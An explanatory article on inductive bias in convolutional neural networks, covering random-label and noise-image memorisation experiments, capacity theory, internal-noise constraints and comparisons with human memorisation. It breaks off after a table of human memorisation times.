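# Do convolutional neural networks have human-like inductive biases? The evidence from noise and QR codes

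## What an inductive bias is and what a convolutional network builds in

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program for sorting images into categories, and its early layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image. CNNs date from the 1980s and came to dominate computer vision after 2012, when one did exceptionally well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Vision scientists began using them as models of human and animal sight, partly because activity inside the networks predicts some of the activity in a monkey's brain when both are given the same pictures.

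Researchers have also trained the same networks on thousands of noise images, whose pixel values are random and independent of one another, with a category name assigned to each image at random. The networks learn which name goes with each image, a task no person can do. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, an essay on machine learning, the physicist Roberts (2021) asks what the inductive bias of such models can be if they succeed at such a task.

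An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learner favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. In their survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote a 1980 definition by Mitchell that means nearly the same thing.

A small example shows why every learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the task is to predict y when x is 3. The rule y = x fits all the points. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added product is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 9. Multiplying the added product by any constant gives another rule that fits, so there are infinitely many such rules, and the data alone don't determine which one to use. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) compares two standard methods that make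 different assumptions and so can make different predictions from the same data. Linear regression assumes a straight line and would predict 3 here. A nearest-neighbour method copies the y value of the closest training point and would predict 2.

Roberts illustrates this with black-and-white images of nine pixels. There are 2⁹ = 512 such images, and 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) ways to assign one of two labels to each. Even if a learner has the right labels for 511 images, two complete labellings are consistent with what it knows, and they disagree about the last image. So, averaged over all possible labellings, no method beats a coin toss on an image outside the training set. This is called the no-free-lunch theorem. But real categories have regularities. Cats, for example, have whiskers and pointy ears, and a learner whose bias suits such regularities can do much better than chance.

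### Restrictions and preferences

Some inductive biases are restrictions, which make certain solutions impossible for the learner. Others are preferences, which leave every solution possible but let the learner reach some more easily or sooner.

A method that can only produce straight lines has a restriction. If a fourth training point turns up at (3, 9), no straight line passes through all four points, and more training will not help. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to replace this restriction with a preference. The learner may use a polynomial of any order, y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and training minimises

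error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

so that a coefficient on a higher power of x costs more than the same coefficient on a lower power. Take γ = 2. The line y = x has a penalty of 2 × 1² = 2. The rival rule multiplies out to 3x − 3x² + x³, and its penalty is 2 × 9 + 4 × 9 + 8 × 1 = 62. Both fit the original points exactly, so of the two rules the line wins. Once the fourth point arrives the line is wrong by 6 and the cubic is still exact. Provided the penalty counts for little next to the error, the cubic now wins.

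Wilson tried a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of this sort. It gave reasonable descriptions of both simple data and complicated structured data, and it also fitted pure noise perfectly. So at least one kind of learner has a strong bias toward simple solutions and can still fit data that have no simple solution, though this does not show that CNNs are the same.

The distinction is older than deep learning. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on decision trees, contrasts a method that searches a limited set of rules completely with one that can express any rule but searches from simple rules to complex ones. Riddle considers the second kind of bias more desirable. A single learner can also have both, as Riddle notes, and a CNN does.

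### From pixels to a category

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of 1,024 numbers. A filter is a smaller grid of weights, for example 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If every row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, a patch of uniform brightness gives a sum of 0, while a patch with black pixels (0) down its left side and white pixels (1) down its right side gives 3. This filter detects vertical edges. The network slides it across the whole image and records the sum at each position. With some padding at the borders, these sums form a new 32 by 32 grid called a feature map. The network then applies a simple non-linear function, which in most modern networks sets negative values to zero. One layer contains many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps.

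The network applies pooling between some of its layers. In a common version, it keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which shrinks a map from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16. If an edge moves by one pixel, the pooled map often stays the same. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, each number depends on a large part of the image. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, grant that this hierarchy could in principle give CNNs a bias towards shape, since shapes, unlike colours, lend themselves to being built up from smaller parts.

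The output layer has one score for each category. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability is the network's answer.

All the weights start at random values. Training then compares the network's output with the correct label by means of a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right category. With ten categories a blind guess of 10% costs 2.30, and a probability of 90% costs about 0.11. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers it:

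new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

Training repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a small batch of images. The network learns its filters this way, so nobody writes them by hand. The edge filter above is an example of one it might learn.

The designers fix the pattern of connections in advance. In a fully connected layer, each output has a separate weight for each input, so going from a 32 by 32 image to a map of the same size takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. The 3 by 3 filter needs 9 (both counts leave out the constant that a layer usually adds to each sum). Two restrictions produce the difference. The first is locality, which means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. Locality alone would reduce the number to 1,024 × 9 = 9,216. The second is weight sharing, which means that the layer uses the same nine weights at every position.

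*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) explains that locality and weight sharing suit photographs because nearby pixels tend to vary together, distant ones much less so, and the statistics of one part of an image resemble those of another. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a dissertation on efficiency in deep learning, credits weight sharing with large gains in generalisation and data efficiency. When a filter learns to detect a pattern in one part of an image, it can detect that pattern in every other part too.

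Using the same filters at every position may be too restrictive even for photographs. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) describes a layer that learns several sets of filters and blends them in different proportions at different positions. This layer outperformed both ordinary convolution and layers that share no filters between positions on three image collections (handwritten digits, small photographs and faces).

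Neither restriction concerns objects, outlines or viewpoints, and neither prevents a CNN from using noise. A filter computes its sums the same way on a noise image as on a photograph, and the fully connected layers near the output of many CNNs can treat each position differently, so the whole network can tell images apart by where a particular speckle falls. Any bias towards shape would have to come from somewhere else, such as the stacking of layers or training. Battaglia and colleagues list several features of training that affect the outcome, including penalties on large weights, the optimisation algorithm and the addition of altered copies of the training images. For this reason *Engineering a less artificial intelligence*, a paper comparing networks with brains, uses "inductive bias" for the joint effect of architecture and learning rule. An engineer can identify a CNN's restrictions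 from its design, but its preferences are much harder to identify that way, and finding them takes experiments.

### Fitting, memorising and generalising

Many of those experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and dogs. Researchers train a network on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the share of test images. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10% on either set.

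A network can reach 100% training accuracy and still be at chance on new images. This happens when it is trained on random labels, which the experimenter assigns by chance, so that no rule connects the images with their categories. A network that correctly classifies all 50,000 such training images must have memorised them, meaning that it fitted them one by one without learning a rule that carries over to new examples.

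A network's capacity is how much arbitrary data it can fit under a given training procedure. The definition includes the procedure because gradient descent may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Arbel and colleagues cite a proof that even a simple two-layer network can represent any labelling of its training examples once it has more weights than examples. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) reports that networks trained with standard methods fitted significantly fewer examples than they had weights. CNNs fitted more examples per weight than fully connected networks or vision transformers, a newer design without convolution, even when the labels were random. Locality and weight sharing therefore did not prevent memorisation in those experiments.

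Generalisation, when the term is used alone, means accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images, which is what the CIFAR-10 test set measures. Out-of-distribution generalisation is accuracy on images that differ in kind from the training images, such as the same test photographs with a tenth of their pixels turned black or white. A network can do well on the first and badly on the second. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "green below" predicts the label as well as "cow" does. New photographs from the same source will not show which rule the network learned, but a photograph of a cow on a beach will. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the category, is called a shortcut. Here again, two rules agree on every training point but disagree on a new one.

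### The biases of human vision

Shape bias is the tendency, in people or networks, to classify an object by its shape when shape conflicts with texture, colour or another cue. It is the best documented bias of human vision, and Malhotra and Bowers review the evidence. In a 1988 experiment, people recognised line drawings of objects about as fast and as accurately as full-colour photographs, even where colour would have helped to identify the object. In another study from that year, adults and children aged two and three learned a name for an unfamiliar object and were then asked which other objects it applied to. Both groups relied on shape more than on size or texture.

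Psychologists also say that human vision tends to group the parts of a scene into objects, using rules such as whether the parts are close together or aligned. Another bias is tolerance of changes in viewpoint. *Feature blindness*, a paper on object recognition in people and networks, points out that people recognise a chair from many angles and distances, in many kinds of light, and whether it is wood or glass.

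Whether people are born with these biases is unsettled, and Malhotra and Bowers leave the question open. A child may rely on shape from the start, or may learn over the first years that shape is the most dependable guide to what a thing is. People rely more on shape as they grow from early childhood to adulthood, which fits learning, but an innate bias could also strengthen with age. For an adult in a laboratory, the origin makes little difference to the definition, because the training data are the images of the experiment and everything the person learned earlier acts as an inductive bias on the new task. The origin matters much more when people are compared with a network that starts from random weights.

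### The inference from noise

The argument from noise connects these human biases with the behaviour of CNNs. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Human vision has inductive biases towards shape, towards grouping parts into objects and towards features that survive a change of viewpoint.
2. These biases make noise images hard for people to learn, because noise contains no shapes, parts or objects.
3. Any learner with the same biases would also find noise images hard.
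4. CNNs learn noise images easily.
5. Therefore CNNs lack these biases.

Malhotra and Bowers come close to this reasoning when they cite CNNs' ability to learn random pixel patterns as one sign that shape may have no privileged role in these networks. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) support the second step in *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*. They describe human vision as specialised in detecting regularities, and noise as the complete opposite of a regularity. They also say that a serious model of biological vision should fail at the tasks where animals fail.

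But they suspect that the difference arises instead because CNNs have too much capacity for the tasks they are trained on. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue the same in *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*. If they are right, people may fail on noise mainly because they cannot store thousands of arbitrary pairings, and the second step gives the wrong reason for that failure.

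The third step depends on what sort of bias people have. If human biases were restrictions, a learner that shared them could not fit noise, and the step would hold. If they are preferences, a network might favour shapes whenever an image contains any and still memorise speckle when there is nothing else to go on, as Wilson's polynomial does with noise. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a dispute about language models, claims more generally that soft constraints matter more in large networks than hard limits on what the network can represent. Someone who accepts this can still make the weaker argument that a strong preference for shape should make noise very slow to learn. Whether that argument works depends on what "easily" means in the fourth step. Tsvetkov and colleagues report that CNNs do take longer to learn arbitrary data than photographs, but by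 less than a factor of ten.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers caution that people and models learn in vastly different environments, so a difference in performance may reflect the training rather than anything fundamental. An adult who fails to learn noise images has spent decades looking at objects, while a CNN that starts from random weights has no such experience. The bias the CNN lacks could be one that people are born with or acquire by looking at things.

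## Networks that fit random labels and random pixels

The fourth step of the argument from noise is that CNNs learn noise images easily. The main support for it comes from experiments that addressed a different question. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked why networks with more weights than training examples do well on new images. They adapted a randomisation test from statistics, in which they destroyed any relation between the images and their labels, trained again with the same settings and looked at what changed. They expected training to fail or slow down substantially because there was no longer a rule to learn, but it did neither.

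### Six versions of CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Three versions use the original photographs and differ only in their labels. The first has the true labels. In the second, the labels are partly corrupted, meaning each one has a fixed chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen category. In the third, all the labels are random, so a photograph of a dog may be labeled "airplane".

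The other three versions change the pixels. In the "shuffled pixels" version, the experimenters rearranged the pixels at random, but in the same way for every training and test image. The images look like speckle to a person, but a rule still connects them with their categories because each original pixel position always moves to the same place. In the "random pixels" version, each image has its own random rearrangement. This destroys all shapes but keeps the colors, so an image of a ship at sea stays mostly blue. In the "Gaussian" version, the experimenters replaced every pixel value with a random draw from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the photographs, so nothing of the original image remains.

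Zhang and colleagues tested two small CNNs. One is a version of Inception, which runs filters of different sizes side by side, and the other is a version of AlexNet, the CNN that did so well on ImageNet in 2012. They also tested two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 512 units each. For most of these runs they turned off regularisation, meaning measures that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results without regularisation.

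| Network | Number of weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CNN) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (CNN) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 × 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

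All four networks memorised the random labels completely or almost completely, but performed at chance on the test images. The networks also fitted the versions with altered pixels, including Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so would probably have raised training accuracy to 100%.

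Regularisation did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. With a penalty on large weights, the small Inception still fitted all the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomly flipping the images and rotating them by up to 25 degrees during training, a way to teach a network to tolerate changes of viewpoint. The small Inception needed longer training but still fitted 99.28% of the random labels.

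The partly corrupted labels are more informative about bias. The networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, at every level of corruption. Yet their test error rose only gradually, reaching 90%, the error rate of random guessing, when all the labels were random. So a network can memorise the wrong labels and still learn a rule from the right ones that works on new photographs. Wilson found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that, like his polynomial, has a built-in bias towards some functions.

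### Training time, and why noise came sooner than photographs

Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The scale on their graph of the slowdown runs from one to four times the training time for true labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found a similar ratio with another CNN. They counted the passes through the training set the network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. According to a curve fitted to their results, the number of passes approaches about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for noise images as the training set grows. They ran each condition only once, so the difference between 35 and 29 may be due to chance, but both are much larger than 10.

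In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, too, the network began to fit noise images sooner than randomly labelled photographs, even though the photographs contain something to recognise. The researchers suggest that this happens because noise images are further apart from one another than photographs of the same category are.

Some arithmetic makes this plausible. The networks received images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, which is 2,352 numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two Gaussian noise images, the squared difference between corresponding numbers averages 2, so the squared distance between the images is about 4,704. The distance is therefore about 69, with a standard deviation of about 1 across pairs. Two photographs of similar cars can be much closer than that. If one is labelled "frog" and the other "ship", the network has to amplify the small differences between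 them to produce different outputs. A change of weights that makes "frog" more likely for one car also tends to make it more likely for the other. Noise images interfere with one another far less. In a simple linear model, a training step on one noise image typically changes the output for another by only about 2% as much as it changes the output for the first.

Zhang and colleagues offered this as a possibility but did not test it. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) gives the same explanation for its finding that both CNNs and fully connected networks could fit more examples when the images were Gaussian noise. Attri and Guth's results are less favourable to it. Their networks needed to be wider (more filters per layer) to memorise noise images than to memorise randomly labelled photographs, and with large batches some never finished memorising the noise. However,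 Attri and Guth stopped training after 100 passes through the data and found that training on noise became unstable, whereas the 2024 experiments continued until the network had settled. The disagreement may therefore be about how hard it is to train on noise rather than how much noise a network can hold.

If the explanation is right, these networks fit noise easily because of the distances between lists of random numbers. This is unrelated to whether they would prefer shape over another cue in an image that contains both.

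### A network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any n different points, each described by d numbers, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that gives every point whatever value one likes. The network computes

c(z) = w₁ × max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ × max(a·z − bₙ, 0).

Here z is the input, and a is a list of d weights. The weighted sum a·z, computed as in a filter, turns the input into a single number. Each of the n hidden units subtracts its own threshold b from that number and sets negative results to zero. The output is the sum of these results, weighted by w. The d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights make 2n + d parameters in total.

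The proof has three steps for choosing these numbers, and three points in two dimensions are enough to illustrate them. In this example, the points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The network has 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 weights.

1. Choose a so that no two points get the same number. With a = (1, 2), the three points become 1, 2 and 3.
2. Place one threshold just below each of these numbers: 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The point at 1 now activates only the first hidden unit, the point at 2 activates two units, and the point at 3 activates all of them.
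3. Solve for the output weights one at a time:

0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

Each equation contains one new unknown, so there is always a solution. If the desired outputs were 0, 1 and 1 instead, the same steps would give the weights 0, 2 and −4. Each additional point adds one more equation of the same kind and one hidden unit, which can correct the output at that point without changing the earlier outputs.

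For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives 102,352 weights, and the small Inception has about 16 times as many. Even fewer weights than the formula gives can be enough. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, review later constructions. In the one that uses the fewest weights, the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of points, if the points are not too close together.

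The network in the proof is useful only for memorising. Halfway between the points at 2 and 3, whose outputs are 0 and 1, it gives −2. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and its network is fully connected. Dirksen and colleagues note that researchers have studied the memorisation capacity of CNNs much less. They do point out that a CNN whose output is, by design, completely independent of an object's position can never fit a labelling that gives an image and a shifted copy of it different labels. This doesn't affect the experiments with noise, because two noise images drawn independently are almost never shifted copies of each other.

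### Rademacher complexity

The results troubled learning theorists because several standard explanations of generalisation work only if the learner cannot fit random labels. One uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is.

Take n training images and toss a coin for each, to label it +1 or −1. Then search the set for the rule that agrees best with the coins, and score that rule by the share of images it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best score over all possible tosses:

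average over σ of [ largest value over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the coin for image i and h(xᵢ) is the answer of rule h, also +1 or −1.

A set with only one rule has a complexity of 0, because a fixed rule agrees with half the coins on average. Now suppose the set has two rules, "always +1" and "always −1", and there are three images. In 2 of the 8 possible tosses, all the coins agree, so one rule scores 1. In the other 6, the better rule gets two images right and one wrong, so it scores 1/3. The average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 8 = 0.5. A set of rules that can match every toss has a complexity of 1, the maximum.

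The measure matters because it limits how much worse a rule can do on new images than on its training images. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the limit for two categories. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.02. If the complexity is 0.1, a network that makes no training errors will be wrong on at most 12% of new images. If the complexity is 1, the limit is 102%, which guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues argued that networks fall into the second case because they can fit random labels. Their experiments used ten or more categories, but they expected the same with two.

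Rademacher complexity depends on what a learner can fit, so it takes account of restrictions and ignores preferences. Wilson points out that other limits, some of them decades old, do take preferences into account. One of them starts by giving every possible rule h a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

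Suppose a rule's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so that simpler rules get more weight. For a rule that takes 8,000 bits and makes no training errors, with n and δ as before, the limit on the test error is about 24%. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits, and the limit rises above 100%, as it should. The same network could learn either rule. Wilson concludes that the experiments never called for a new theory of generalisation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished their paper in 2021, with a survey of later work, as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They acknowledge significant progress but still consider a full mathematical account challenging.

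### Equal on noise, unequal on photographs

The most useful comparison in the table above for the question of bias is between the small Inception, which is a CNN, and the fully connected network with three hidden layers. They have nearly the same number of weights, and both fitted all the random labels and all the true labels. But on new photographs, the CNN scored 85.75% and the fully connected network 52.39%.

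Both networks saw the same training images and classified every one correctly, so the 33-point difference in test accuracy must come from something other than the data, which is by definition an inductive bias. Most of the difference presumably comes from convolution, though the designs differ in other ways too. For example, Inception uses batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer during training. The small Inception scored 82.00% without it, so batch normalisation accounts for less than four of the 33 points. A penalty on large weights raised the fully connected network's score only to 53.35%.

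Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast without training a network. They used a kernel method, which classifies a new image by its similarity to every training image and can fit any labels exactly. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 46% when it used the pixels directly, and 17% when the images first passed through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters. The filters were untrained, so the improvement came from the structure of the convolutional network.

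The ability to fit noise therefore doesn't distinguish a CNN from a fully connected network, even though their biases differ greatly, so it is a poor test for subtler biases such as a preference for shape. CNNs may still lack human-like biases, since a bias that helps with photographs could depend on texture or colour.

One problem is that the test is easy for networks of this size. Each random label, drawn from ten categories, carries about 3.3 bits of information, so 50,000 labels carry roughly 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight of the small Inception. *Local Redundancy* (2026) trained a vision model on random data until it could memorise no more, at about 1 bit per weight. If the small Inception has a similar capacity per weight, the random labels used only about a tenth of it.

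### How many examples each architecture can fit

A harder test is to find the point at which each network fails. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* trained each network on a small set of images and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, started again from new random weights with a larger set. A network's measured capacity is the size of the largest set it fitted perfectly. To rule out stopping too soon as the cause of a failure, the researchers checked that the loss had stopped falling and that no small change of weights would lower it further. They also repeated each failed run three times. Existing datasets were too small for some of these measurements, so they generated 20 million artificial images in ten categories.

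Networks generally fitted fewer images than they had weights, but CNNs fitted more when the images had their true labels. Fully connected networks never did. The experimenters then shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues had done. This reduced the capacity of CNNs, because neighbouring pixels no longer came from the same part of the image, but did not change the capacity of fully connected networks. CNNs could also fit far more correctly labelled images than Gaussian noise images, whereas fully connected networks could fit more of the noise images.

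So noise does reveal a difference in bias when the experimenter compares how many noise images and how many photographs a network can fit. The more a network's capacity rose when true labels replaced random ones, the smaller the gap between its training and test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.93 for CNNs and −0.87 for fully connected networks. One would expect this if the networks are biased toward some solutions without excluding others. According to the paper, the experiments covered only a few settings of each factor, and a different criterion for a perfect fit could change the numbers somewhat.

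### Memorising networks and new images

A network can memorise individual images even when it is trained on true labels. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on correctly labelled ImageNet photographs and added an extra output layer to predict which of 100,000 arbitrary labels each photograph had been given. Only the extra layer learned from the arbitrary labels. It eventually got about 70% of them right, so the rest of the network, while learning the categories, had kept enough detail to tell individual photographs apart. Discouraging the network from keeping this detail raised accuracy on new ImageNet photographs by 1.5 points. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 categories, the same method made a CNN less accurate on new images. They suggest that memorising unusual examples helps when a category has few of them.

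To test how networks classify new images when there is no rule to learn, Attri and Guth trained 20 CNNs that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks mostly agreed about new photographs when trained with true labels. With random labels, they agreed about the training images but disagreed about new ones, although each network became very confident in its answers. Their answers for any given new photograph were spread evenly over the ten categories.

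Attri and Guth take this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise arbitrary labels, but that may go too far. When the inputs were noise, the networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked its answers independently. With randomly labelled photographs they disagreed somewhat less, so they may still have shared some tendencies. In both cases, the training data gave no reason to prefer one category over another for a new image, and each network's answer depended largely on its starting weights.

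## People and networks given the same random patterns

The argument from noise assumes that people cannot learn noise images. They almost certainly could not learn 50,000 of them, but that failure could be due to the number of images rather than the noise. A test with few patterns is more informative. Tsvetkov and colleagues ran one for their 2023 paper, and people still learned extremely little.

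This fits poorly with the researchers' preferred explanation, that CNNs have too much capacity. Learning a few arbitrary pairings takes little memory. With twenty patterns in two categories, for example, the labels would carry 20 bits of information, less than a seven-digit telephone number (about 23 bits). People can learn the names of twenty new colleagues, which is a harder set of pairings. So some of the difficulty probably comes from the patterns themselves. People may be unable to tell one patch of speckle from another, or to remember the difference long enough to attach a name to it. This is close to the second step of the argument from noise, that people have difficulty because the patterns lack shapes, parts and objects.

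The capacity explanation could still hold if a pattern without regularities takes up more room in memory than a face does. Giving the same people photographs with random labels could separate the two explanations, because the pairings would be just as arbitrary but people could recognise the images.

### Three limits on a network

If CNNs learn noise because they have capacity to spare, a network with less capacity should fail on noise but still sort photographs. Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) tested this with the small Inception and small AlexNet networks that Zhang and colleagues had used. They trained each network for 100 passes, either on CIFAR-10 or on the same number of Gaussian noise images, and repeated every setting with four different random starts. They made three changes to the networks, each with some basis in biology, and tested them alone and in combination.

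One change was internal noise. Each time a unit in any layer except the last produced an output, the program added a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The researchers raised the standard deviation of these numbers from 0 to 1.2 in small steps. Brains are also noisy, in that the same stimulus often produces a different response each time. The largest source of this variation is the synapses, which release slightly varying amounts of neurotransmitter.

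They also created a bottleneck in the first layer by cutting its filters from 96 to 2 in the small Inception and from 200 to 8 in the small AlexNet, the fewest possible without lowering accuracy on photographs. They expected this to make noise images harder to learn, because learning them may depend on details as small as individual pixels.

The third change was to the activation function, the non-linear function that a network applies to each weighted sum. The researchers replaced the usual function, which has no upper limit, with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), whose output lies between 0 and 1.

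Internal noise was the only change that by itself made the noise images harder for the networks to learn. With the bottleneck alone, the networks still fitted these images perfectly, and the sigmoid function alone did not seem to reduce their learning either. As internal noise increased, training accuracy on the noise images fell. In networks with unbounded outputs, this accuracy reached chance when the internal noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, while accuracy on photographs dropped only slightly. Adding a bottleneck to a network with internal noise did make some difference, especially at moderate noise levels such as 0.2. Tsvetkov and colleagues (2023) likewise found that internal noise had the strongest effect and was the only change that could reduce performance on random data to chance by itself.

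The bottleneck may have done so little because plenty of detail could still get through. A colour photograph has three numbers at each position. After a first layer with two filters, the small Inception still has two numbers at each position, each stored with 32 bits of precision. The small AlexNet has eight filters, so it has more numbers per position after the first layer than before it. Telling 50,000 images apart takes only 16 bits. Tsvetkov and colleagues note that the precision of the outputs makes the severity of the bottleneck hard to calculate, and they suggest rounding the outputs in future experiments.

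Internal noise removes this precision. If a unit's output varies across images with standard deviation s, and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the most that the output can convey about an image is

½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits.

With s = 1, the limit is about 6.6 bits when σ is 0.01 and just under 1 bit when σ is 0.6.

A network can still classify photographs despite internal noise because many units carry the same evidence. Suppose a unit's output is on average 0.5 higher for cats than for dogs, and the internal noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. A guess based on this unit alone is right about 66% of the time. Averaging 25 such units cuts the noise to 0.12, and the guess is then right about 98% of the time. The network could also use 25 units to recognise a single noise image, but that would leave fewer units for the other noise images, whereas all 5,000 cats can share the same 25.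 On this account, internal noise makes memorising harder but does little harm to a rule that covers many images.

Internal noise is also an inductive bias by the definition used so far, because it makes a network favour solutions that withstand small disturbances. The experiment therefore changed the networks' inductive biases as well as the amount they could store.

### Capacity or a block on noise

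The results so far could also mean that internal noise interferes specifically with noise-like patterns and leaves the network's capacity for everything else unchanged. Tsvetkov and colleagues checked this by training networks with high internal noise (a standard deviation of 0.8) on smaller sets of images. They varied the number of categories from ten down to two and the number of images per category from 1,000 down to 10. The labels contain about 33,000 bits in the largest of these sets and 20 bits in the smallest, compared with 166,000 bits in a full set of 50,000 images.

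Training accuracy on noise images rose above chance and kept improving as the sets became smaller. Accuracy on photographs also improved, though it was high throughout. The researchers conclude that internal noise reduces a network's capacity but does not prevent it from learning unstructured images.

The control rules out the possibility that internal noise makes noise images impossible to learn. It is less decisive against the possibility that internal noise makes each image harder to learn, because a smaller set would still be easier than a large one. Photographs with random labels would again be a useful test. They contain all the regularities of ordinary photographs, but the network has to memorise their labels, so a loss of capacity should hurt performance on them, while a difficulty with speckle should not.

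An earlier study, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), reached the opposite conclusion. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues added internal Gaussian noise to networks that were learning random labels and concluded that it did not curb memorisation. They also found that it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Tsvetkov and colleagues did not. Tsvetkov and colleagues think the results conflict mainly because of the amount of noise. In their networks, the effect became most prominent at about twice the highest level tried in the 2017 study. The tasks also differed, since the 2017 study randomised the labels and Tsvetkov and colleagues randomised the images. They leave open whether a direct replication would remove the disagreement. If stronger internal noise stopped networks from fitting noise images but not randomly labelled photographs, that would undermine their capacity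 explanation.

One might also expect reducing capacity to make a network's vision more human-like in other ways. People handle distorted photographs much better than CNNs do, and Tsvetkov and colleagues chose the two kinds of distortion for which earlier researchers had found the largest gaps between the two. One adds a random amount to the brightness of each pixel, and the other ("salt-and-pepper" noise) turns a share of the pixels black or white. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on distorted ones.

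Among the networks with unbounded outputs, the one without internal noise did best. Sigmoid networks with moderate internal noise did slightly better than their baseline on salt-and-pepper images, but only when the distortion was mild. Adding a bottleneck to these networks extended the advantage to both distortions. The gains were modest, and the 2023 paper reports little benefit for out-of-distribution generalisation.

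These networks are evidence against treating failure on noise as a sign of human-like biases. Like people, they fail to memorise large sets of noise images, but most of them are no better than ordinary CNNs at recognising distorted photographs. A network can therefore lose its ability to memorise noise without gaining whatever makes human vision robust.

### How fast people memorise

The 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, which gives a rough idea of how hard the original task would be for a person. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how quickly people take in information, including two from memory contests.

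In one contest, competitors study pages of random binary digits for five minutes and then write down as many as they can. The record holder recalled 1,467 digits, or about 5 bits per second of study. In another, competitors memorise the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards. There are 52! ≈ 2²²⁶ orders, so the order of a pack carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder looked at the cards for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find rates close to 10 bits per second in many other activities, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

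| Rate | Time for 166,000 bits |
|---|---|
| 5 bits per second (binary digits) | 9.2 hours |
| 10 bits per second (typical of many tasks) | 4.6 hours |
| 18 bits per second (playing cards) | 2.6 hours |

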